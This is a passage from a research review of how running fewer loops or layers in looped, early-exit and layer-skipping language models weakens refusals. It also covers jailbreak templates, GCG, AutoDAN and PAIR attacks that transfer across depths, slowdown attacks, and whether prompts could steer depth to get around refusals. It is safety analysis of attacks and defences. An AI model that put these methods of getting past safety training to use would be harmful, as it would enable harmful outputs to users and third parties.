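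The refusal direction also forms late in Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, where the direction three quarters of the way through the layers had a similarity of only 0.531 to the final one. An ordinary model cut off at that point also lacks a settled refusal direction, but it can't write a useful answer, whereas a shallow Ouro model can.

### Huginn, and ordinary models with fewer layers

Huginn repeats only its middle block, and its developers trained it with an average of 32 repetitions. As released, it had an unsafe-response rate of 0.455 at full depth, so it refused too unreliably to test whether fewer loops weaken refusals. Azizi and colleagues therefore gave it standard safety training, applied only at the final loop, which lowered that rate to 0.031.

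| Loops | Unsafe-response rate | Coherent answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.432 | 42.7% |
| 4 | 0.194 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 0.040 | 97.3% |
| 16 | 0.031 | 98.5% |
| 32 | 0.031 | 98.1% |

Running fewer loops weakened Huginn's refusals too, but only after a much larger cut. Huginn was as safe at half its depth as at full depth, and nearly as safe at a quarter, whereas the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro models became less safe at half. How far an operator can cut loops before refusals weaken evidently varies a lot between looped models.

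For comparison, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary models with 28 layers each. Cutting whole quarters of the stack left Qwen3-1.7B unable to do maths at all, so they also tried smaller cuts. In both models, these reduced maths accuracy proportionally more than the refusal gap. With two layers removed, Qwen3-1.7B kept 62.5% of its GSM8K accuracy and 89.4% of its refusal gap. With one layer removed, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct kept about half its maths accuracy and 81% of its refusal gap.

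This control has a narrow usable range. When two layers were removed from Qwen3-1.7B, only 35% of its answers to harmful prompts passed the filter. When one was removed, nearly all passed, but the difference between refusal and maths was small enough to be due to chance.

An ordinary model can lose most of its refusals and keep its maths ability, as Li and Harris found in a Qwen model with a trained router. Azizi and colleagues' conclusion that refusal is the last ability an ordinary model loses, and the first a looped model loses, is therefore too general. They cut layers out of an ordinary model that had never run without them, whereas Li and Harris used a router that had learned which layers to skip.

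### Combining fewer loops with jailbreak templates

Azizi and colleagues also put 100 harmful prompts into each of three standard jailbreak templates. One discourages refusal openings, one asks for a compliant opening, and one asks for a reply in the voice of a fictional character. These are the unsafe-response rates for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking on the plain prompts and with the character template:

| Prompt | Four loops | One loop |
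|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.080 | 0.447 |
| Character template | 0.717 | 0.830 |

The template and the single loop together raise the rate by less than the sum of their separate effects. The template raises it by 0.637 and the single loop by 0.367, so adding both to the baseline would give 1.084, which is more than all the prompts. The researchers describe the two effects as adding, but that can't be literally true.

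A better description is that each change independently removes a share of the safe responses. At four loops, 92% of plain prompts get a safe response. The template cuts this to 28.3%, or about 31% of its former level, and running one loop cuts it to 55.3%, or about 60%. If the two act independently, the safe share with both is

0.92 × 0.31 × 0.60 ≈ 0.17

which gives an unsafe-response rate of 0.83, the rate that Azizi and colleagues measured. With about 100 prompts, the match could be partly luck. But there is no sign here that the template works especially well on the shallow model. It had already defeated most refusals at full depth, which left little for the shallower setting to add.

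The two weaker templates give a more worrying result at two loops:

| Prompt, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | Four loops | Two loops |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Discourages refusal openings | 0.110 | 0.260 |
| Asks for a compliant opening | 0.298 | 0.462 |

Halving the loops hardly affected plain requests but made both templates succeed about 15 percentage points more often, so the combined effect of a template and fewer loops was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Each difference is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 3 or 4 points to 26 or more. FlexiDepth had the same pattern, with small losses on plain requests and large ones on disguised requests. An operator who tested Ouro-2.6B-Thinking at two loops using only plain requests would probably conclude that it was still safe.

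### Attacks built at one depth and run at another

Wang and colleagues tested attacks built for a specific number of loops. They used Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, four sets of harmful requests and three automated methods. GCG searches for token strings, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request. For each combination of request set and method, they built separate attacks at each of the model's four loop counts, then ran every attack at all four. This gave 48 attack sets and 192 test settings per model. They used the HarmBench classifier to judge the answers.

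The table shows the percentage of answers judged harmful. The attack figures are averages over all three methods and all four depths at which the researchers built the attacks.

| Released model | Prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.88 | 39.26 | 26.92 | 24.44 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Attacks | 29.91 | 48.94 | 61.79 | 61.10 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.07 | 21.72 | 29.64 | 28.32 |
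| Ouro-2.6B | Attacks | 48.09 | 70.18 | 72.89 | 71.47 |

Without attacks, both models were safer at four loops than at one, which Wang and colleagues summarise as getting safer with depth. However, the smaller model improved by less than two points and was least safe at two loops, while the larger one was safest at two. Under attack, the trend was stronger and went the other way. Attacks succeeded about twice as often at three or four loops as at one in the smaller model, and about one and a half times as often in the larger.

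Attacks also transferred between depths. The next table gives attack success rates, in per cent, at the depth each attack was built for, at a different depth, and when a success meant that any of the four versions worked.

| Method | 1.4B, same depth | 1.4B, other depth | 1.4B, any version | 2.6B, same depth | 2.6B, other depth | 2.6B, any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 74.14 | 54.58 | 89.97 | 81.82 | 73.99 | 94.82 |
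| AutoDAN | 49.60 | 43.77 | 74.10 | 51.62 | 51.49 | 81.26 |
| PAIR | 61.21 | 41.74 | 74.90 | 85.65 | 64.12 | 97.65 |

An attacker who doesn't know how many loops a service runs would therefore lose only part of an attack's effectiveness, and with AutoDAN almost none. The "any version" figures are harder to interpret because the attacker gets four attempts. If an attack works 55% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of four succeeds 96% of the time, even if all four were built at the same depth. To show that using different depths helps, Wang and colleagues would need to compare these results with those of four attacks built at one depth.

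Transfer could also account for some of the rise with depth. Suppose an attack succeeds 70% of the time at the depth it targets and at similar depths, but 30% of the time elsewhere. If loops two, three and four resemble one another but not loop one, the average success rate over all four attack sets is 40% at loop one and 60% at each of the others. Loop one would look more resistant even though it is just as vulnerable to attacks made for it.

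Fine-tuning changed how safety varied with depth. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on safety examples and then used standard preference training, both only at loop four. On plain requests, Ouro-1.4B then gave harmful answers 33.94% of the time at one loop, 6.33% at two, 4.14% at three and 26.52% at four. Unexpectedly, the model was much less safe at the loop that received the training than at the two before it. Much of the apparent safety at two loops came from refusing indiscriminately, as the model also refused 63.20% of XSTest's harmless questions. At three loops it refused 21.20% of them.

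Some of the harmful answers at loop four may be drafts that the model then rejected. The fine-tuning examples teach a model to write a planned answer and check whether it is safe before replying. In one published example from the larger model, the four-loop answer contains a summary of a harmful plan, then a judgement that the plan breaks the model's rules, then a refusal. The classifier counted this as a successful attack. A user would see the draft, so the answer isn't harmless, but this is a different failure from never refusing. After the same training, the classifier judged a higher share of the larger model's loop-four answers harmful for plain requests (54.30%) than for attacks (37.58%), which also suggests that the score isn't a clean measure of refusals.

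The same prompt can alternate between safe and unsafe as the number of loops changes. One GCG attack on the larger fine-tuned model, built at loop one, failed at loops one and three but succeeded at loops two and four. So neither adding nor removing loops makes every prompt safer.

### Why the studies disagree

Azizi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested the released Ouro-1.4B model on plain requests, but their results differed. At four loops, the unsafe-response rate was 7.9% in the first study and 24.44% in the second. When the model ran only one loop, the rate more than tripled in the first study but barely changed in the second. The studies used different requests and judges, but broken text may explain much of the difference in trends. Only Azizi and colleagues removed broken answers, and Wang and colleagues' judge is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as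 harmful.

A rough correction is possible if the same share of answers was broken in both studies and none of the broken ones counted as harmful. In Azizi and colleagues' test, 58.5% of Ouro-1.4B's answers to harmful prompts were coherent at one loop, 88.1% at two, and 92.3% at three and four. Dividing Wang and colleagues' rates by these shares gives:

| Ouro-1.4B, harmful share of coherent answers | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
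|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 44% | 45% | 29% | 26% |
| Attacks | 51% | 56% | 67% | 66% |

After the correction, the model gets safer with more loops on plain requests, as in the other studies. The rise under attack shrinks but doesn't disappear. The correction is least certain for attacks, because the coherence figures come from plain prompts and attacks may cause more broken text.

The type of attack probably matters too. Azizi and colleagues used fixed templates that people wrote without any particular depth in mind, and these worked better on shallower models. Wang and colleagues used searches guided by the model's own responses, which may make better progress on a model that follows instructions well. Najmuldeen and Mousavi likewise found that GCG, a search attack, made less progress at a shallow exit. Both looped studies tested the released Ouro-1.4B. On that model, the template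 that discourages refusal openings succeeded 14.6% of the time at four loops and up to 35.4% with fewer, though the character template's success rate hardly changed, from 70.1% to at most 72.1%. Wang and colleagues' attacks were about as successful at four loops as at any other depth. Differences between versions of Ouro therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. Differences in requests and judges still could, because neither study ran both kinds of attack under the same conditions.

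Looped and ordinary models are easier to reconcile by asking what training prepared them to do at reduced depth.

| Set-up | Preparation for reduced depth | Ability at reduced depth | Refusals at reduced depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro with two loops | Next-token training at every loop | Mostly survives on easy tasks | Weaken in the smaller models |
| FlexiDepth and whole-layer Router-Tuning | Training on general text to choose which layers to skip | Mostly survives | Weaken sharply |
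| Qwen models with layers removed | None | Falls quickly | Outlast ability |
| Balcony's exits on Llama 3 | Training to match the full model on educational text | Poor at the shallowest exit | Unknown |

In the first two rows, training made the reduced model good at ordinary text but included little or no reward for refusing. The model can still write, but it refuses less reliably. The Qwen models were never trained to write with layers missing, so they lose the ability to write before they stop refusing. Balcony's exits were trained to match the full model on educational text, which contains few harmful requests, so this training would teach them little about refusing.

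This explanation fits the results but hasn't been tested. One could test it directly by removing a few layers from an ordinary chat model, retraining the rest on general text until the model's ability recovers, and checking whether refusals recover too. If refusals don't recover, the difference between looped and ordinary models lies mostly in training. If they do, repeating the same weights may have an effect of its own.

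Two other explanations are possible. The first is that later layers receive unfamiliar input, which may contribute to FlexiDepth's unsafe answers. This fits Ouro less well, because its readout learned to predict text from the state after every loop, but it could still affect refusals if fine-tuning tied them to the state after loop four. The second is that weak safety training is part of the cause. The released looped models have at most 3.5 billion parameters, and none seems to have had the extensive refusal training of a major commercial chat model. A larger model with stronger refusals might lose fewer of them at two loops, as Ouro-2.6B-Thinking did on plain requests.

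Because of this disagreement, an attacker steering depth would need to know whether to reduce or increase the number of loops. A plain request to Ouro-1.4B-Thinking is more likely to get a harmful answer at one or two loops than at four. But an automated attack on Ouro-1.4B is more likely to succeed at three or four loops, so the attacker would do better to keep the model looping.

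## Attacks that make adaptive models compute more

Slowdown attacks are the best evidence that an input can control how many layers a model uses. They push the model towards full depth, where it usually refuses more reliably, so they don't themselves threaten refusals. But they show how well an attacker can steer the model's path in a chosen direction, and how much of the input's meaning survives the attack. The first experiments, from 2020, were on image classifiers.

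### Keeping an image classifier unsure

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, built DeepSloth, an attack on image classifiers with early exits. These classifiers stop at the first exit whose prediction has high enough confidence or low enough entropy. DeepSloth alters a picture too faintly for people to notice, adjusting the changes until every exit gives all the labels about the same probability. Such a prediction has close to the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy, so it fails both kinds of exit rule and the model runs to its last layer.

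Ordinary attacks, which only try to make a classifier wrong, don't make it compute more. They make its exits confident in a wrong label, and the model stops at a confident exit. One such attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 87% to 3% and made it exit earlier.

Hong and colleagues compared models using a measure called efficacy. They plot the share of inputs that have exited against the share of a full run's computation used so far, and efficacy is the area under that curve. It roughly equals the average share of computation saved, so it is close to 1 if nearly every input stops very early and 0 if none stops early. For example, if half the inputs stop after a quarter of the computation and the rest run to the end, the curve is at 0 for the first quarter and at 0.5 for the remaining three quarters. Efficacy is then 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, which matches the average saving of 37.5%.

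These are the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for two of the classifiers:

| Changes to the picture | VGG-16 efficacy | VGG-16 accuracy | MSDNet efficacy | MSDNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 88% | 0.89 | 85% |
| A new pattern for each picture | 0.01 | 13% | 0.06 | 17% |
| One pattern per class | 0.47 | 35% | 0.82 | 32% |
| One pattern for all pictures | 0.62 | 65% | 0.85 | 65% |

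Patterns made for individual pictures removed nearly all the computational savings. A single reusable pattern had much less effect, and random noise had even less, lowering efficacy by about 3% at most. Making a new pattern takes more computation than the attack wastes, which limits its use for raising someone's computing bill. This would matter less in depth steering, because an attacker may be willing to use a lot of computation to get one harmful answer.

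The attack is more damaging when a small device runs the model up to its first exit and sends only the difficult pictures to the cloud. In that set-up, it raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on CIFAR-10, and from 7.4 to about 11 on a harder dataset. The paper's summary describes the increase as 1.5 to 5 times. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that this figure compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each picture, not with the normal delay.

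All these results assume the attacker has full access to the model. Without it, an attacker can make patterns on a different model and hope they transfer. Patterns made on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but patterns made on VGG-16 hardly affected MSDNet.

DeepSloth normally ruins accuracy, but Hong and colleagues largely avoided this by changing the target so that each exit slightly favoured the correct label. VGG-16's efficacy was then 0.02, and it still labelled 81% of pictures correctly. An attacker can therefore control depth on images while largely preserving the model's answer. Steering a language model's depth would need similar control over text, and words are much harder to adjust than pixels.

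### Slowing down text classifiers

In *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to text with an attack called WAFFLE. They tested it on three 12-layer early-exit classifiers: DeeBERT, PABEE and PastFuture, which also estimates what later exits will predict.

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a word with another word. WAFFLE tries near-synonyms with the same part of speech and keeps only replacements that a separate model rates as close enough in meaning. Among these, it looks for ones that raise a slowdown score. The score for one exit is

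1 − (distance from an even split) ÷ (number of classes − 1)

where the distance adds up how far each class's probability is from an even split. Suppose an exit with two classes gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Each is 0.4 away from 0.5, so the distance is 0.8 and the score is 0.2. If a replacement word changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the distance falls to 0.1 and the score rises to 0.9.

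WAFFLE combines the scores from all the exits. The attack also works on PABEE, which waits for exits to agree. This is probably because exits close to an even split often disagree.

The table shows results on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The ordinary attack is TextFooler, which WAFFLE adapts.

| Classifier | Efficacy, original text | Efficacy, ordinary attack | Efficacy, WAFFLE | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, WAFFLE |
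|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 63% | 51% |
| PABEE | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 79% | 57% |
| PastFuture | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 74% | 51% |

For a 12-layer model, these figures correspond to DeeBERT's average exit moving from about layer 8 to layer 11. PABEE already used more than nine layers on average, and WAFFLE raised that to more than eleven.

The replacements didn't always keep the meaning. In one example, "Mount Olympus" became "Install Olympus", which moved the exit from layer 8 to layer 12. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from sentences whose meaning had changed. An attacker steering depth would also have difficulty preserving the meaning.

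The share of words WAFFLE replaced was unrelated to how much the model slowed down. Of 100 altered texts, 84 had a subject that didn't match its verb and 31 had a changed name. Coalson and colleagues think such errors slow the model because its training text rarely contained them. But errors can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary attacks produced similar ones and barely slowed the models. The researchers suggest that ordinary attacks make the exits confident in a wrong answer, as those attacks did with images.

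*Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023) found that ordinary attacks didn't slow text classifiers much, but an attack that used every exit's prediction slowed them substantially. However, according to Gu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Varma and colleagues found that several ordinary attacks did slow multi-exit BERT models as a side effect. How much ordinary attacks slow a model may depend on the exit rule and the task.

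WAFFLE's altered texts transferred poorly between different base models. Texts made on a BERT version of PABEE lowered an ALBERT version's efficacy on RTE only from 0.22 to 0.21. Altered texts kept about half their effect when transferred between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points.

The researchers also looked for a word that would slow the model whatever text followed it. Of 1,000 randomly chosen words, "unable" worked best. Putting it before each sentence in a film-review test lowered efficacy by 9%, and three copies lowered it by 18%. The effect is small, but it shows that text unrelated to the task can change the depth.

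An attacker may not need a copy of the model. *SlowBERT* (2023) describes an attack that estimates the exit layer from the model's response time. This would be harder with a busy chat service, where response times also depend on other users' requests.

### Defences against slowdown

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a model's training data. It raised the image model VGG-16's efficacy under the DeepSloth attack from 0.01 to between 0.32 and 0.44, but lowered its accuracy on normal images from 89% to about 72%.

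It failed against WAFFLE. PABEE's efficacy fell to 0.04 before any attack, meaning that almost no inputs exited the 12-layer model early, so an attack could not slow it further. When the researchers let it exit more readily, its efficacy stayed at 0.13 or below in all but one case, where it reached 0.65 but accuracy on RTE fell to 53%, close to guessing.

Varma and colleagues had more success by training on texts with about 20% of the words randomly swapped or replaced. Gu and colleagues report that this lowered the average exit layer under attack from 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4. Accuracy on normal text dropped by 8 to 18 percentage points.

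Rewriting the input was a better defense against WAFFLE. Coalson and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct 50 altered texts from each of two tests. On MNLI, which is similar to RTE, PastFuture's average exit layer fell from 11.5 to 7.5 and its accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the average exit layer fell from 9.6 to 7.1 and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Grammarly, a grammar checker, barely changed the exit layers.

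Running a large chat model to save a few layers of BERT uses far more compute than it saves. The researchers also didn't test attackers who knew about the rewriting and prepared for it. Image experiments that Gu and colleagues describe suggest this could matter: attackers who adapted to the defence defeated all twelve methods of cleaning up pictures, including some that used random changes. *MOAT* (2026) proposes protecting adaptive vision transformers with random transformations, so it would need to pass the same kind of test.

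### Networks that skip layers through a gate

FlexiDepth's routers are more like the gates that choose which layers to run in another group of image models. In SkipNet, each gate computes a score between 0 and 1, and the model runs the layer only if the score reaches 0.5. A slowdown attack changes the image to raise these scores.

The first such attack was ILFO in 2020. In *GradMDM*, Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023) found that ILFO's changes could open some gates while closing others. They built a new attack that reduced this interference, and compared the two by how much of the saved computation each restored. For example, if a network normally uses 60% of its full computation and an attack raises this to 90%, the attack has restored 30 of the 40 percentage points saved, or 75%.

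| Network and dataset | Saving lost to ILFO | Saving lost to GradMDM |
|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, ImageNet | 81.4% | 99.3% |
| SkipNet with extra training to skip layers, ImageNet | 49.6% | 73.4% |
| SkipNet with extra training to skip layers, CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| DVT, a vision transformer with adaptive depth, ImageNet | 85.0% | 98.3% |

The attack's success depended heavily on how the developers trained the gates. On CIFAR-10, GradMDM removed 99.1% of the ordinary SkipNet's compute savings but only 30.0% of the savings in a version with extra training. One successful attack on a router therefore doesn't show that all routers are easy to control.

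The attack also didn't have to change the network's answers. GradMDM by itself reduced SkipNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 36.2%. When Pan and colleagues also required the attack to keep the correct label, accuracy stayed at 77.5% and the attack still removed 99.3% of the saving in computation.

Some attacks designed for early exits also worked against layer-skipping gates. Hong and colleagues tested SkipNet on images they had made to keep MSDNet from exiting early. SkipNet's average computational saving fell from about 50% to 32%, though its accuracy also fell, from 94% to 37%.

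*A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) argues that this weakness is general. If a score that changes smoothly with the input determines how much a model computes, an attacker can move that score just as they would move a classifier's prediction. FlexiDepth's routers use such a score, but a chat model's user can change it only by changing words, which gives much less precise control.

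### Slowing down generative models

Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish attacks on the computation in each run of a model from attacks on the number of runs. A generative model runs repeatedly to produce an answer, so attackers can waste a lot of computation just by making the answer longer.

Most of the recent attacks on chat models make the model compute more. *OverThink* (2025) hides decoy problems in material that a reasoning model reads, such as a web page. On one question-answering test, the model wrote up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens and still tended to give the expected answer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) adds text before the prompt to make the answer as long as possible. Neither attack is designed to change how many layers the model runs for each token.

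Paraphrasing the input mostly failed to stop *OverThink*, although rewriting had helped against WAFFLE. This is probably because WAFFLE relied on odd wording, which a rewrite can correct, while *OverThink*'s decoy problem is part of the text's meaning and survives paraphrasing. A depth-steering prompt could rely on either wording or meaning.

Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, came closer to attacking the computation behind each token. They targeted speculative decoding, the draft-and-check process that LayerSkip uses. They placed 20 tokens of attack text in a document to make the full model reject more drafts. The same tokens worked on new documents for the same task, but finding them required full access to the model.

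The largest slowdown came when Vicuna-13B summarised news articles using the EAGLE-3 drafting method. The attack reduced the number of tokens produced by each run of the full model from 5.68 to 1.77, so the model needed 3.2 times as many runs per token. When the model sampled its tokens at random, the attack made decoding slightly slower with speculative decoding than without it. 20 random tokens made almost no difference on the news and maths tests.

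The attack also damaged the answers. In that news test, with the model always choosing its most likely token, the summaries' ROUGE-L score fell from 24.2 to 9.7. In tests on maths problems, the researchers then penalised changes to the full model's predictions. In most cases this restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy, but it also removed 66% to 95% of the attack's effect.

In the one exception, a separate small model wrote the drafts, and the attack aimed to make its predictions differ from the full model's. Even with the penalty, the number of tokens per run fell by 12% to 16%. Jones and colleagues point out that a separate drafting model reads the attack text directly, while several of the other methods work from the full model's own hidden states. The same difference could matter for routers. A router that works from the chat model's hidden states may be hard to influence without changing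 the answer, while a separate routing model might be easier to influence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

A prompt can also influence routers inside a generative model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of the parallel feed-forward networks, or experts, in a layer. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called RepetitionCurse, which used prompts of repeated tokens to send every token to the same experts. On Mixtral-8x7B, this made responses take about three times as long, because some devices were overloaded while others sat idle. The attack changed which experts processed the tokens but didn't change how many layers the tokens went through.

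No published attack appears to make a generative model run more layers per token. Gu and colleagues describe dozens of slowdown attacks in their sections on adaptive computation and language generation, and none does this. The 2020 and 2023 results on classifiers are still the most direct evidence that an attacker can control depth.

### What carries over to chat models

The language models' exit rules are similar to the classifiers'. CALM measures confidence by the gap between the top two tokens, much as the classifiers' rules measure confidence, and FlexiDepth compares a router's score with a threshold, just as SkipNet does. An attacker with full access to one of these chat models could reasonably expect some control over how many layers it runs.

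A classifier such as DeeBERT chooses one exit for the whole text, from at most 12 layers, while FlexiDepth makes 16 routing decisions for every token. FlexiDepth's answers averaged 358 tokens in Li and Harris's test, which means about 5,700 decisions per answer, plus those for the prompt. The attacker writes only the prompt, and so can influence the routing of the answer's tokens only indirectly.

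This makes it harder to control the whole answer, but depth steering may only require control over the prompt and the first few words of the answer. However, the attacker may need to get several specific decisions right. A slowdown attack that gets 90% of decisions right has almost completely succeeded. But if avoiding a refusal requires the model to skip five specific layers for one token, and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of causing each skip, all five skips will happen only 59% of the time.

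Some designs are easier to slow down than to speed up. *River-LLM* (2026) describes sequence-level exit, in which all tokens in a sequence must exit at the same layer, set by the token that needs the most layers. One difficult token can therefore make the whole sequence use more layers, while an attacker who wanted the sequence to exit early would have to make every token easy.

Defences against slowdown also don't automatically protect refusals. Gu and colleagues consider a strict limit on computation the most direct way to control how much computation an attack can cause, but such a limit doesn't stop a prompt from making the model compute too little.

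## Whether a prompt can make a model compute less and answer unsafely

A slowdown attack succeeds if it makes the model run more layers. A depth-steering attack has to make the model run fewer, and the model must also stop refusing and still write something useful. No published study appears to have shown this on a language model with early exits, layer skipping or mixture-of-depths blocks. Najmuldeen and Mousavi set the depth themselves, as did Azizi and colleagues. Li and Harris let a router choose the path, but did not use prompts written to influence it.

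This is only weak evidence that steering is impossible. Few researchers have had time to try it, since most direct measurements of refusals at reduced depth date from October 2026.

### Forcing the model to full depth

Researchers can check whether skipping layers contributed to an adaptive model's harmful answer by running the same prompt again with no layers skipped. If the model now refuses, the harmful answer depended on skipping layers; otherwise, the prompt is an ordinary jailbreak.

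Suppose researchers try 200 altered prompts on a layer-skipping model and get these results. The counts are invented.

| | Safe at full depth | Harmful at full depth |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with layer skipping | 90 | 10 |
| Harmful with layer skipping | 40 | 60 |

With layer skipping, 100 of the 200 prompts succeed, an attack success rate of 50%. Sixty of them also succeed at full depth, so they are ordinary jailbreaks. The other 40 succeed only because the model skips layers. Another 10 prompts succeed only at full depth, which brings the full-depth success rate to 35%. The difference between the two rates is therefore only 30 prompts, which undercounts the 40 that depend on skipping.

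Li and Harris print two prompts that belong with the 60. One puts a request for a fake skincare testimonial inside a two-persona jailbreak, and the other presents a planned disappearance as the plot of a crime novel. FlexiDepth gave harmful answers to both, but so did the original Llama with all 32 layers running. Without that comparison, a reader could easily have blamed the router for FlexiDepth's answers.

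Even the 40 prompts that succeed only with layer skipping don't prove steering. The model may have barely refused them at full depth, and it may skip the same layers however the attacker words the request. Researchers would need a comparison set of 200 prompts that alter the same requests about as heavily but without trying to influence the router. If 38 of those also succeed only with layer skipping, targeting the router has added almost nothing. If only five do, steering is a much more likely explanation.

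They could also record which layers the model skips on the plain request and make it skip the same ones on the altered request, at least for the words the two share. If the model then refuses, the change in which layers were skipped caused the harmful answer. If it still complies, the new wording probably worked by changing what the remaining layers computed.

A model that samples tokens at random will change some answers between identical runs, so researchers should run each setting several times or make the model always choose its most likely token. They should also include harmless prompts, because a refusal that returns at full depth means little if the model refuses everything at that depth.

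The model also has to work normally at full depth. For Ouro, that means running four loops, and FlexiDepth with every layer running is almost the original Llama. But a mixture-of-depths model trained from scratch may never have sent every token through its routed blocks, so forcing it to do so could change its answers for reasons unrelated to refusals.

### What FlexiDepth's results suggest

Li and Harris ran a test close to this one by turning FlexiDepth's skipped layers back on. They report overall rates instead of results for each prompt, so nobody can fill in the whole two-by-two table. The rates still give a minimum number of answers that depended on skipping.

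On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the unsafe-response rate fell from 41.67% with layer skipping to 7.6% at full depth. Even if every prompt that succeeded at full depth also succeeded with skipping, about 82% of the unsafe answers given with skipping depended on it. This minimum is approximate because the two rates seem to come from samples of different sizes. On HarmBench's plain requests, the rate fell from 11.9% to 5.0%, so the minimum is 58%. On JailbreakBench's plain requests, the rate was 2.0% in both settings.

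Skipping therefore reduces safety much more on disguised requests, which is consistent with the disguises pushing the router onto a less safe path. This evidence is only suggestive, because people and models wrote the disguises to defeat ordinary chat models, so any effect on FlexiDepth's router is accidental. The test sets also contain different requests, and a disguise usually makes a prompt longer.

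The same pattern could appear even if the disguise had no effect on the router. If the disguise had already brought the model close to complying, skipping the same layers for both requests could make it comply with the disguised request but still refuse the plain one.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which layers FlexiDepth skips on each kind of prompt. Li and Harris show the routes for only a few words of two prompts, but their cost figures allow a rough estimate of how much it skips overall. At full depth, Llama-3-8B needs about 0.015 trillion operations per token, or roughly two for each of the 7.5 billion weights it applies. On WildJailbreak, Llama used 3.969 trillion operations for an average prompt and answer. FlexiDepth's answers were 234.6 tokens longer, so at full depth it would have needed

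3.969 + 234.6 × 0.015 ≈ 7.49 trillion operations

It actually used 7.07 trillion, so skipping saved only about 6%. The same calculation gives a saving of 20% on GSM8K's maths problems. As a check, the calculation gives 22% for ShortGPT, the compressed model that always runs 24 of Llama's 32 layers, which is close to the 25% of layers it omits.

FlexiDepth may have skipped more on the prompts than on the answers. If the whole reduction in computation on WildJailbreak came from the prompts, FlexiDepth would have skipped about a fifth of their computation, equivalent to six or seven of the 32 layers. That is about the same proportion as on the maths problems, so the disguised prompts don't seem to make FlexiDepth skip unusually many layers. They could still make it skip a few that matter for refusals, but a thin safety margin is the simpler explanation.

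### Inputs that mislead only the early exits

The closest thing to a successful steering attack comes from older work on image classifiers. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, altered images so that every early exit gave a different label from the last layer, which kept its original label. A classifier that stopped early on such an image would therefore mislabel it.

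The tests used early-exit versions of three networks and two sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred). An attack counted as a success only if it made every early exit misclassify the picture and left the last layer's label unchanged.

| Network | Success on CIFAR-10 | Success on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 35% | 86% |
| MobileNet | 11% | 97% |
| ResNet-56 | 81% | 96% |

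An input can mislead a network's shallow layers without changing the final result, but the attacker has to aim for that. Two ordinary attacks, which did not try to preserve the last layer's label, did this on at most 2% of pictures.

Haque and Yang think the attack works less well when a network's exits depend closely on one another. On CIFAR-10, it typically misled all of MobileNet's exits except the last two, which are only two layers apart. It worked much better on ResNet, whose exits are further apart. They conclude that adding exits makes a network more resistant. If the same is true of language models, CALM, which can stop after any layer, would be harder to attack this way than Balcony, which has only three early exits.

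An attacker trying to steer depth, though, would need to mislead only the exit where the model stops, not every exit. In that respect, steering is easier than the task in the experiment.

In another respect it sets an easier one, because it counts a wrong label as a success regardless of the exit's confidence. If an exit gives the wrong label but isn't confident enough to stop, the picture goes on to later layers, and the last layer gives its original label. The results therefore don't show how often the classifier would have stopped at an exit that gave the wrong label.

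The attack also required full access to the network. When Haque and Yang tried the altered pictures on a different network, its last layer gave 38% to 89% of them the same label as the originals. Among those pictures, the attack misled an average of only 0.7 to 3.3 early exits.

A similar attack on a chat model would need a prompt that makes a middle layer confidently predict a compliant first word while the last layer still predicts a refusal. The attacker would have to find this prompt by changing words instead of pixels. The model would then have to write a whole useful answer for the attack to succeed, whereas an attack on a classifier needs only one wrong label.

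### Earlier exits as a side effect of ordinary attacks

An attacker might also make a model exit sooner without trying to. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* reports that two ordinary attacks, TextFooler and A2T, had this effect on DeeBERT in QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. DeeBERT's efficacy, which is roughly the share of computation saved, rose from 0.36 to 0.40 under TextFooler and 0.41 under A2T. In this 12-layer model, that moves the average exit from about layer 7.7 to layer 7.2 or 7.1. Accuracy fell from 92% to 67% under TextFooler and 74% under A2T, so the attacks probably made the model exit with high confidence in some wrong answers.

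Efficacy rose in only these two of the 34 combinations of classifier, task and ordinary attack that the researchers tried. It stayed the same in one and fell in the other 31. The same attacks made PABEE and PastFuture exit later on QQP.

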